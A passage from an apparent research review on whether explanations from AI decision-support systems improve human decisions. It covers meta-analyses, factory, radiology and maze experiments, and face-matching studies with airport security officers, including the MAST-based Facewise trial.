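In recent work, Guo and colleagues try to estimate the possible benefit before anyone builds a full experiment. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the best choice. They calculate how well this person would do knowing only how common each outcome is, and how well with all the information about each case. The difference is the largest benefit possible in theory.

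Suppose nine in ten red frames surround harmless objects. An officer who dismissed every frame would be right 90% of the time, so even perfect use of the images could add only ten percentage points of accuracy. But that officer would miss every weapon in a framed bag, so the calculation is useful only if the agency scores decisions by their consequences.

An ideal decision-maker who has seen the AI's output and everything the AI used to produce it gains nothing from an explanation. The software computes the explanation only from those two things, so the explanation can't contain anything new about the case. It can therefore benefit real people only by helping them notice or use information they would otherwise have missed.

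Operators often haven't seen everything the AI used, though. An incident handler may learn from an explanation that a file contacted an unfamiliar server. That fact might be just as useful in a plain list of the file's behaviour, without any claim about its effect on the score. A good test would give one group the list and another the explanation.

The next step is to measure how much of the available information people don't already use, which Guo and colleagues call the human-complementary value. They compare it with the behavioural value, which is people's score with the explanation minus their score without it. In the fake-review experiment, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations could still have helped a lot. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and most of the explanations contained almost no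 information that their decisions didn't already reflect. The effects on accuracy in that experiment ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

Guo and colleagues made these calculations after the results were known, so they have yet to show that the method predicts new results. Their advice to test some operators without explanations first, to find out what they miss, is still sensible. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the work, adds that anyone proposing an explanation method should specify the task it will improve and how people should use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar measure to design explanations, including a variant of SHAP, but leaves their effect in real deployments to future work.

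### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

A sound comparison can still give the wrong answer for homeland security if its participants or conditions differ too much from those in the field. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers, who might have done too well on their own to leave room for improvement. An experienced screening officer may have less to learn from an explanation than a student would, or may be better at spotting a bad one.

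Dangerous items are also far more common in most tests than in real screening. Half of the 128 images in the first experiment by Sterchi and colleagues contained a prohibited item, whereas almost every real bag is harmless. Earlier studies they cite found that people report fewer threats when threats are rare, which lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Officers who expect to find nothing might also use an explanation mainly as a reason to dismiss an alarm.

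Unrealistic AI accuracy is harder to avoid. About a third of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, which lets researchers choose how often it errs. Researchers have a good reason to include many errors, because if an AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 images contain only 50 wrong outputs. With 50 wrong outputs in each condition, the margin of error on c could be as much as 20 percentage points, so the test could barely distinguish the excellent explanation in the earlier example from a useless one.

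Evaluators can include extra errors in the test, measure c and f separately, and then put the real error rate into the inequality. This corrects for the higher error rate in the test, but not for its effect on how people behave. People who have watched an AI fail in a quarter of cases will probably check it more closely than officers whose system hardly ever fails, so c and f may both be different in service.

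Time pressure is the easiest condition to reproduce, but researchers often leave it out. The car-price experiment made people look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, but a screening officer may have to clear several bags in that time.

An agency could deal with several of these problems by switching explanations on and off at random between shifts at a working checkpoint. It would have to plant test items, because real weapons are too rare for it to measure a hit rate. Turek reports that measures of an explanation's effect can change over time, so the agency should also let officers practise for some weeks before counting the results.

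## Do explanations improve people's decisions, and what decides whether they do?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's answer has improved people's decisions very little. Most of the benefit comes from the answer itself. A few experiments have found large gains, and researchers have some idea why. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside homeland security, from factories, hospitals and online participants who judged reviews or solved mazes.

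### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. The meta-analyses discussed here use Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.1 is a gain of one percentage point.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 papers. People who received AI advice with explanations did much better than people who had no AI (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice without explanations (g = 0.09). The second comparison, which covered about 7,700 people, isolates the effect of the explanation.

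Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger effects. Haag rated each study's risk, partly by checking whether the researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups. In low-risk studies, g was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the average to 0.07, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

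Chance did not explain about half of the variation between results. But when Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, that share fell to 15%, and the average stayed at about 0.10. So most of the experiments are consistent with one small benefit, and a few unusual ones account for much of the literature's reputation for contradictory findings. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the average, which was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

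An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence had a significant effect on either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways.

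Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

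In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better.

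| Comparison | Source | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person and AI against the person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person and AI against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
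| The same, with explanations but no feedback | Berger and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| The same, with explanations and feedback | Berger and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But the last row is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave feedback may have succeeded for some other reason.

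### A clear success in a factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest positive result. In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All of them saw a reference image of a faultless product and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a saliency map, a heatmap that highlighted where the AI had located a possible defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

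Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages people's accuracy on defective and faultless items so that the more common kind doesn't dominate.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
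| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more correct scores and caught more wrong ones, and they took no longer, at about five seconds per image. Nearly three-quarters of them outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists improved in a different way. Those with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped because those without heatmaps rejected more than a quarter of its correct answers. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32 to 23 in every 100 X-rays without a lesion.

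Two features of the factory experiment limit what an agency can conclude from it. Given its accuracy, the AI was wrong about at most 14 of the 200 images, so the high rate at which workers overruled its mistakes is based on few cases. The heatmap also showed workers where to look, which the score didn't. A plain arrow pointing to the same spot might have worked just as well, without being presented as an explanation of the AI's reasoning.

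### Experiments that found little or nothing

Saliency maps have a much weaker record overall. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found that maps sometimes improved performance, but often had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or detecting a bias, than when they had to judge the image. The benefits came mostly when the AI was wrong in tasks about the AI, and mostly when the AI was right in tasks about the image. The radiologists fit this pattern, but the factory workers do not. The method used to make the map had surprisingly little influence.

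*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports one of the larger trials of saliency maps, in which 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced this to 8.4 years, and adding a saliency map reduced it to 8.0, but the further improvement was not significant. Giving the AI a name and a picture also produced an average error of 8.0 years. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of one year, so a big effect from the saliency map is unlikely.

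If an AI is much more accurate than its users, explanations can raise their scores just by making them more likely to agree with it. To avoid this weakness in earlier research, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering logic questions. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what they achieved when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

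These experiments differed from the factory study in several ways. The factory workers were doing their own job, with an AI that was more accurate than most of them had been when shown only the score. They could also compare the highlighted part with a picture of how it should look. Chu's participants were lay people, and a photograph can't establish a person's age with certainty. Bansal compared explanations with an answer shown with a confidence level, which already helps people decide when to be careful. No experiment varied all these conditions, so the reasons for the different results have to be inferred from experiments on particular mechanisms.

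### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation may make an AI look competent regardless of what the explanation contains. To test this, researchers can show people bad explanations and see whether they trust the AI less.

Chu and colleagues kept the AI's estimates the same and changed the maps. Some participants saw maps from a second model that had learned to rely partly on the background of the photograph. Others saw random maps that highlighted the edges of the picture instead of the face. Neither kind significantly reduced how closely people followed the AI. People rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a seven-point scale, giving the genuine maps 5.4 and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

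This supports only half of the theory. People didn't penalize the AI for bad explanations, but the genuine maps didn't significantly increase agreement either. There is stronger evidence that explanations in fluent text make people more compliant. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw written reasons for the recommendation. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, the evaluators were more inclined to follow an incorrect recommendation when it came with reasons, and did better without the reasons.

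The "correct" answers in that experiment were four human experts' judgements, and experts can be wrong about which inventions will succeed. Still, the result fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that the fullest explanations of car prices led people to follow more advice of both kinds.

### Attention drawn away from the rest of the case

Feature attributions and saliency maps direct people to whatever influenced the AI. If the AI overlooked something important, they may overlook it too.

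Haag cites an experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) in which people made investment decisions. Explanations of the AI's predictions changed how much weight participants gave to each piece of information and how they thought the task worked. In some cases their decisions got worse. People who adopt an AI's priorities can become less useful as a check on it, because they start to make the same mistakes.

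The radiology experiment is a partial counterexample. The AI alone found only 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions. If heatmaps had confined the radiologists' attention to the highlighted areas, they should have missed more of the lesions that the AI missed, but they found as many as the radiologists without heatmaps. Their training, which teaches them to search the whole image, or their caution about missing disease may have protected them. They also used only about 11 of the 42 seconds they were allowed per image. People with less training or less time might not do as well. The most direct test would be to place a second target outside the highlighted area.

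### When checking costs more than it saves

Overreliance can be a sensible way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

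Five experiments tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, and the AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, the route did not affect overreliance when the mazes were small (10 by 10 squares) and people could easily solve them themselves. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit on medium mazes (25 by 25) but didn't find one, so the route apparently had to save people substantial effort to help.

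In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A route described in words ("left, up, right, up") was harder to check than a highlighted one, and marking the part beyond the wall in a different colour made errors easier to see. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, and people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were hard.

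A simple formula shows how these factors combine. As before, let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let v be the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, h the harm of accepting it and t the effort of checking, with h and t both measured in seconds. Ignoring the risk of rejecting a correct output by mistake, checking is worthwhile if

e·v·h > t

Suppose that e is 0.20, v is 0.90 and h is 60 seconds (these values are invented). A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than 10.8 seconds. A small maze that takes five seconds to solve is worth checking with or without a highlighted route. If a large maze takes 90 seconds to solve, people without the route will tend to accept the suggestion. Following a highlighted route for eight seconds is still worthwhile. The formula therefore predicts what happened on the small and large mazes.

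It also predicts that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check is worth about one second, and even the highlighted route takes too long. In security work, h may be enormous for the agency if the error is a missed bomb, but an officer who faces a growing queue every day and has never seen a real bomb may treat h as small.

### Explanations that allow no check

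*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't allow this.

They compare two explanations that look alike. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia giving Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

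Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. Two of these involved trivia and encyclopaedia questions, two involved multiple-choice questions on which the AI offered interactive arguments, and one was the maze task. In 21 of the other 24 cases, people and AI together did not outperform both. They did in the remaining three, which included two of Bansal's tasks, but the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce that result, and adding explanations brought no detectable overall improvement.

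This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and it is easy to decide that an explanation "allowed verification" once people have used it successfully. They list saliency maps among the explanations that don't allow verification, yet the factory workers could compare the component highlighted by the heatmap with the reference image and see whether anything was wrong. Whether an answer can be verified depends on the task and the user as much as on the method.

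If users can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, assisted by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. The benefit depends on verification, since someone who always accepted the AI's answer would be right only 10% of the time. The calculation also assumes that checking takes no time or effort and is never mistaken.

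Checking an explanation can often confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but if the route passes through a wall, there may still be another way out. Similarly, a doctor who sees that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor must then make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has prevented blind agreement but saved no work.

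Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A highlighted sentence is useful when it proves the answer, even if the AI reached that answer some other way. Only someone who wants to predict the AI's next mistake needs to know what caused the output.

### Explanations that add nothing new

Users may understand an explanation and still learn nothing new from it. Participants in Chu's trial reported looking at the highlighted wrinkles, but people already look at wrinkles when they guess someone's age. Chu and colleagues concluded that participants couldn't learn anything from the explanations that would improve their guesses.

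The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, is the most direct test of this mechanism. Accuracy hardly changed where explanations gave people little new information. People had much more to learn in the fake-review task, but random highlights did nearly as well there as genuine ones. So useful information has to exist, and the explanation has to convey it.

Knowing the subject may help people with a different problem, judging how sure to be. DHInsights reports that doctors who saw explanations written by a language model were not significantly more accurate than doctors who saw only the AI's prediction, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. That could be useful if doctors who are rightly unsure order another test, but the accuracy figures wouldn't show any such benefit because the experiment measured the diagnosis.

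### How well the mechanisms predict results

Together, the mechanisms account for most of the results above. Verification has the most weight in the table because it separates the successes from the failures better than the type of explanation does. Mishra and colleagues take a similar view of the literature, writing that whether people can check a claim for themselves is a better predictor of how far they follow AI advice than whether they get an explanation.

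| Task and explanation | Can users check the answer from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted route | Yes, by following the route | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Factory inspection, heatmap | Usually, by comparing the spot with the reference image | Workers accepted more correct scores and caught more wrong ones |
| Chest X-ray, heatmap | Partly, because the highlighted area still needs interpretation | Radiologists were more accurate but caught fewer of the AI's errors |
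| Age estimate, saliency map | No, because wrinkles don't settle a person's age | No significant change |
| Film or product review, highlighted words | No, because the rest of the text may point the other way | People accepted more answers, right or wrong, with no gain in accuracy |

The other mechanisms explain the direction of the failures. If people can't check an answer and the explanation makes the AI look competent, they tend to agree with the AI more. Their scores then rise if they had been rejecting too much good advice, as the radiologists had, and fall if the AI is worse than they are. If the explanation neither impresses nor informs them, as in the age trial, it has little effect.

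Researchers worked out most of this account from results they already had. A fairer test would be to first classify explanations as checkable or not, ideally by timing how long users take to confirm right answers and reject wrong ones, and then predict which explanations will help. Fok and Weld propose a version of this test in which users must find the nearest of a maze's three exits with an AI's help. They conjecture that showing the route to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because users couldn't compare it with the routes to the other two, but that showing all three routes would.

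Errors were also unusually easy to see in the maze experiments, because every wrong suggestion came with a route that went through a wall. Real systems often give plausible explanations for wrong answers. When they do, making the explanations easier to read would reduce the effort of checking but wouldn't make a check more likely to expose the error, so it might not help.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit remains when the AI is rarely wrong. In the maze experiments, one in every five suggestions was wrong. The factory study suggests that trained workers can stay alert with a more accurate system, but each inspected only 200 images in at most 35 minutes. Nobody in these experiments used the same system for months, long enough to stop looking at the heatmap or to learn where the system tends to go wrong.

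## Do explanations help officers check identities?

The most direct test of explanations on homeland security staff took place at three US airports. Officers who saw fuller information about a face-matching system's answers took longer to make each decision and, on one of two scales, trusted the system more. Any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. In experiments with members of the public, seeing an accurate system's answer improved people's decisions considerably, but adding a score improved them hardly any further.

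### The comparison at the checkpoint

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had placed more than 2,100 face-matching machines at over 250 airports by April 2025, according to *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The traveller puts a passport or driving licence into the machine, which takes a photo of the traveller and compares it with the one on the document. Travellers can decline, in which case an officer compares their face with the document by eye.

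The software turns each picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and calculates a similarity score for the two templates. Vendors use different methods. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, describe a system that uses the cosine of the angle between templates a and b:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

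Real templates typically contain 128 to 512 numbers, but this example uses two. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the score is 0. That system matched two faces if they scored 0.40 or above, so it would match only the first pair.

The numbers in a template don't generally correspond to features people have names for, such as a long nose. A score of 0.35 shows that two pictures fell short of the threshold, but not why. TSA can't explain why either, because IDEMIA, which makes the machines, doesn't tell the government exactly how they work or which images it used to train them. Engineers could still test the system from outside by covering parts of a face.

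According to PCLOB, the officer's screen shows the live photograph, the document photograph, whether they matched, whether the traveller's details agree with flight records, and any screening instructions. PCLOB's list includes neither the match score nor a reason for the result. If there is no match, the officer compares the face and the document by eye and may let the traveller through. The officer does the same manual check whether the camera failed or the software rated the two faces as different, although a different rating is a better reason for suspicion than a camera failure.

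The government chooses the threshold, and raising it stops more impostors but also more genuine travellers. In NIST tests, the algorithm wrongly matched at most 0.001% of pairs showing different people and failed to match fewer than 1% of pairs showing the same person. Even so, nearly every non-match at an airport will be a mistake, because impostors are rare. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor (an invented figure) and the system fails to match 0.5% of genuine travellers. Among a million travellers, it would stop about 5,000 genuine ones and ten impostors, so only about one non-match in 500 would be an impostor.

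An officer overrelies on the system by letting an impostor through because it reported a match, and fails to comply with it by dismissing a correct non-match. Officers may easily make the second mistake after clearing several hundred genuine travellers. A note that the document photograph is old or the lighting poor could help with non-matches, but it would do little about false matches, because a reported match gives the officer no reason to look again.

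### How a bare answer affects people

Officers can make mistakes when they check a face recognition result by looking at the person. This weakens Robbins's argument that face recognition needs no explanation because officers can make that check. Carragher and Hancock cite error rates of 10% to 20% when people match unfamiliar faces in good photographs. In one study they cite, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%.

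The system's answer also influences the check. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. Six pairs showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer. The analysis covered the 343 people who correctly judged two extra pairs of celebrity faces.

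| | No label | Labelled "same person" | Labelled "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged two different people to be the same | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Recognised that both pictures showed one person | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |

The labels changed how readily people said "same", while the differences in d', which measures sensitivity, were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels shifted people's response bias, though the margins are wide enough that a small loss of sensitivity could have gone undetected. Earlier researchers had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, but distraction should have lowered d'. Labels from a computer and from a person had equal effects, even though 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8% distrusted a computer's.

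At a checkpoint, a false match would therefore make the officer's own comparison less likely to catch the impostor, as well as failing to warn the officer. The experiment can't show how large this effect is in practice, because the volunteers had unlimited time and no experience of the supposed system. Howard and colleagues expect the opposite problem with non-matches. They suggest that officers may get into the habit of explaining non-matches away, because most have an innocent cause.

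Labels that are right only half the time could hardly improve anyone's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock mostly used much more accurate labels in their five online experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with an on-screen line such as "Computer says: same". The real system used for these answers had made no mistakes on the pairs, so in most of the experiments the researchers introduced errors on the pairs closest to its threshold.

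| Accuracy of the AI | What people saw | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Answer | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 54.8% | Answer | 73.9% | 73.6% |

People improved with an accurate system and were not significantly worse with a poor one, but they never did as well as the accurate system alone. Those in the first row knew that their system was right 97.6% of the time, and would have got 82 of the 84 pairs right by accepting every answer. They got about 14 wrong on average. The system was wrong about only two, so they must have rejected an average of at least 12 correct answers. They also did worse than unaided people on the pairs that the system got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with the two less accurate systems, not telling people how accurate their system was made no significant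 difference.

In the last experiment, one version of the system made errors only on easy pairs, which more than 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Participants often left these errors uncorrected and overruled many of the system's correct answers, although the researchers had expected them to correct the errors and so outperform the system.

A good explanation could improve these results considerably. People in the first row of the table were 14 percentage points less accurate than their adviser, apparently because they couldn't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

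### Adding a similarity score

The similarity score is the obvious candidate for an explanation, because the system uses it to decide whether two faces match. It doesn't show why the faces are alike, but an officer could at least treat a score close to the threshold as a warning that the system might be wrong.

Carragher and Hancock tried this, with the results shown in the second row of the table. Participants saw lines such as "0.75 (same)" and knew that the threshold was 0.50, but they did not improve significantly more than people who saw only the answer. The two wrong answers in each set had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and no correct answer came within 0.07 of the threshold. Participants could therefore have got every pair right by reversing the system's answer whenever the score fell between 0.44 and 0.56. They would have had to work out this pattern for themselves, and evidently few did.

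*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the actual predictions of a publicly available system that was 92.9% accurate on the study's pictures. In one of its three experiments, 75 people judged 160 pairs, half with only the system's answer and half with a similarity percentage as well. The percentage raised their performance by just 1.13%, and the gain came entirely from cases when the system was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though this could be chance, since only 12 of the 160 answers were wrong.

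The system's wrong answers again tended to have scores close to the cut-off. People could have used these scores as a warning but didn't, though they became more certain of their decisions. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the percentage explained nothing and only made the system look more capable. Explanations in other fields often had a similar effect.

Showing people a similarity score instead of an answer may reduce bias. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Mueller and others in which people who saw only similarity scores were less biased than those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", though they were no more accurate overall.

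Individual results varied widely around these averages. When they saw the percentages, 33 of the 75 participants were more accurate than the system, compared with 26 when they didn't. Another study that Kokje and colleagues cite found that people who did at least as well as the AI were already better than others at matching faces unaided. An agency might therefore gain more by choosing officers who are good at matching faces than by redesigning the display, although Carragher and Hancock found no link between people's unaided ability and how much the system helped them.

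Kokje and colleagues also varied how often the two pictures showed different people. Accuracy did not change significantly when the share of such pairs fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, but people became more inclined to answer "match". At 5%, each person saw only two mismatched pairs among 40, too few to measure how well anyone detects impostors. Even 5% is far higher than the share an officer would see at an airport.

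### The MAST checklist

All these participants were volunteers or students. With DHS funding, a group at Arizona State University tested a richer display on people who check identities for a living. They designed the display using MAST, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a checklist that a public-private team developed in 2019 with support from DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

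MAST adapts the nine standards that US intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. Evaluators score a system from 1 to 4 on each standard, so totals range from 9 to 36. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) used the standards to build two versions of Facewise, a simulated identity-checking system. The sparse version showed enlarged photographs, the document's expiry date and the system's answer. The fuller version added the features in the right-hand column.

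| Criterion | What it asks of a system | What the fuller display added |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Does it identify its sources and methods? | Origin of the training images, and the race and gender of the people in them |
| Uncertainty | Does it indicate and explain its uncertainty? | A confidence score from 0% to 100%, and a warning when uncertainty was too high |
| Distinguishing | Does it separate results from the underlying data? | Warnings about expired, invalid or altered documents |
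| Analysis of alternatives | Does it assess other plausible results? | Probabilities for both "same" and "different" |
| Customer relevance | Does it give users useful information? | Further details on request, and alerts about travellers who might need extra screening |
| Logic | Does it show how it reached its results? | An account of how the system made its decision |
| Change | Does it show how results compare with earlier ones? | A running record of the officer's agreement with the system |
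| Accuracy | Does it make the most accurate judgement possible? | The confidence score again, and the system's performance on its training data |
| Visualisation | Does it use images to clarify its message? | Facial features that strongly influenced the answer, highlighted on request |

Only some of these additions are explanations. The account of the decision and the highlighted features are about why the system gave its answer. The confidence score and training results describe performance, and a warning about an expired passport is unrelated to the face comparison.

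### The Facewise experiment

Salehi and colleagues recruited 152 Transportation Security Officers at three major airports in Arizona, Nevada and California. They excluded six for very slow responses or very low accuracy and randomly assigned the others, 73 to each display. About half the officers had three years' experience or less. To give the officers a sense of risk, the researchers told them in the instructions that a previous officer had failed at the task and been demoted.

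Each officer then had about 30 minutes to decide, for 80 pairs of photographs, whether the person at the checkpoint was the person on the document. Both groups made an initial judgement before they saw the system's answer. They knew the system could be wrong, but not how often.

| | Fuller display | Sparse display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < .001 |
| Trust, first scale (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | .023 |
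| Trust, second scale (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | .188 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% | .097 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | .010 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant. By that standard, the fuller display raised trust on one scale but not the other. Salehi and colleagues suspect that the results differed because only the first scale includes negative statements, such as "The system looks deceptive". Officers also considered the fuller display less risky and more beneficial, but not more credible or easier to use.

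The result for accuracy is inconclusive rather than negative. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about four and a half points. The standardized difference (Hedges' g) is roughly 0.27. That is larger than the average of 0.09 that Haag found for adding explanations to AI advice, but the margin of error includes both 0.09 and zero.

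Officers certainly took longer. DHS measured the whole identity check at 22.8 seconds per traveller, so two extra seconds would lengthen it by about 9%, or by 33 minutes for every 1,000 travellers. A gain of two percentage points might justify the extra time in a test full of difficult pairs. But at a real checkpoint, where nearly everyone is genuine and most comparisons are easy, the display would have far fewer errors to prevent.

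The algorithm's uneven accuracy makes the results harder to interpret. It was 95% accurate on test images during development, but only about 56% accurate on the difficult pairs, many of them siblings. At least 40 of the 80 pairs were difficult, so if it got 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy was at most about 76%, roughly the same as the officers' final accuracy. On the siblings, officers would have lost little accuracy by ignoring it. Greater trust in such a system isn't obviously an improvement, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether officers' trust matched the algorithm's performance.

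The experiment can't show which features mattered because the fuller display differed from the sparse one in at least half a dozen ways. The confidence score might have helped while the highlighted features misled people, or the other way round. Some features appeared only if the officer clicked for details, and Salehi and colleagues don't report how many did. They also don't report separately how often officers caught mismatches and how often they wrongly stopped genuine travellers.

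The MAST ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers built the fuller display to meet the checklist. The higher ratings mainly confirm that officers noticed the additions. The ratings also accounted for about a third of the variation in officers' trust, so an agency that used MAST to choose between systems would probably end up with the one its officers trusted more, which may not be the one that helped them most. The researchers share this doubt, although two of them, including one at DHS, helped develop the checklist. Their paper also reports a smaller test of MAST on a summarising tool for intelligence analysts.

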